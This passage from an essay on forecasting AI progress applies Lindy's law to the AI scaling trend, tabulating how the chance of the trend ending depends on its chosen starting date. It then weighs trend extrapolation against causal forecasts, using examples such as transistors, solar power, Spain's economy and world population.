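At t = T this probability is one half, so the median estimate of the time left equals the present age. The mean estimate is infinite because the formula leaves a substantial chance of extremely long lifetimes.

Alexander dates the scaling era in AI from 2019, seven years before his essay. With that starting date, the chance that the era ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, but other starting dates are possible.

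| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, autumn 2012 | 13.6 years | 13% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 20 months | 55% |
| Faster progress at Anthropic, October 2025 | 7 months | 77% |

Alexander's wording favours the later dates. He says that we should count from the last time the trend changed shape, and both METR's and Epoch's measures became steeper in 2024. If we accept that change and count from it, the probability of a change of pace within two years rises from 22% to about 55%, even though he offers the rule as a default against an early plateau.

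The two figures are compatible because they are about different events. The 55% is the chance that the faster pace since 2024 ends, and the 22% is the chance that the longer run of progress ends. If the faster pace ends, progress could return to the older one, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. Starting from 16 hours, two years at that pace would still lead to about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. The faster trend could also end because progress speeds up further. The 55% is therefore not the probability of a plateau, and anyone who quotes a Lindy estimate has to say which trend would end and what would replace it.

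The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask how long a trend will last when something draws their attention to it, such as a spectacular or disappointing new model. The formula also ignores everything except age. For example, it gives a ninety-year-old an even chance of living to 180, which we reject because we know how long people live.

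### When causes should override the trend

Alexander argues that people who say AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of what drives progress or explain why they reject Lindy's law. This demand is fair, but it applies equally to people who are confident that AI will reach that level soon. Lindy's law gives them little support if the trend is dated from 2024.

A better argument for extrapolation than ignorance is that careful analyses of known causes tend to predict an end to progress too early. Critics of a trend often identify a real obstacle and are right that the current method will run into it, but then another method takes over and the quantity people care about keeps growing. Analysts can see the obstacle in advance but usually can't see the way around it. Transistors fit this pattern, as does the move from pretraining to reasoning.

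When one method stops improving, the next may not be ready to replace it, and progress could stall for decades, as it has for airspeed. Some people cite the "AI winters" as examples of such stalls, when funding collapsed in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Others reply that the best chess programs kept improving through both. But those programs benefited from faster chips, so their improvement is weak evidence that new ideas kept coming.

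The claim that extrapolation "has performed well" also depends on which trends count. Extrapolation worked for solar power and transistors but failed for Spain's economy, which grew every year from 1994 to 2008 and then took until about 2017 to regain its former size. World population growth accelerated for centuries, but for the past 60 years the population has grown almost linearly, by about a billion every 12 years. There is no agreed list of trends that resemble AI. A list of falling technology costs suggests that AI progress will continue, while a list of performance records would contain more plateaus like that of airspeed.

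In some cases, knowledge of causes should clearly outweigh the trend. A baby that doubles its weight in five months will not keep doing so, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. But the IEA and the UN also believed they understood the causes, and for years their models did worse than simply extending the trend. Gelsinger could support his warning by calculating the heat that a faster chip would produce, and Chase could support her forecast with a policy that China had already adopted. By contrast, the UN had no comparable event to support the rebound it forecast, and the IEA kept forecasting the same flat line after each year's data had contradicted it. A causal forecast that has repeatedly missed in the same direction deserves less weight than the trend, however plausible its explanation.

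The causes of growth in AI are clear enough to override the trend for only some quantities. Computing power can't keep growing fourfold a year far beyond 2030, because that would require implausible amounts of electricity and money. No similar calculation exists for how much capability the next training method will add, or when someone will find it. A forecaster can therefore roughly date the end of today's growth in computing power, but for capability must use a default estimate that depends on the starting date chosen for the trend.
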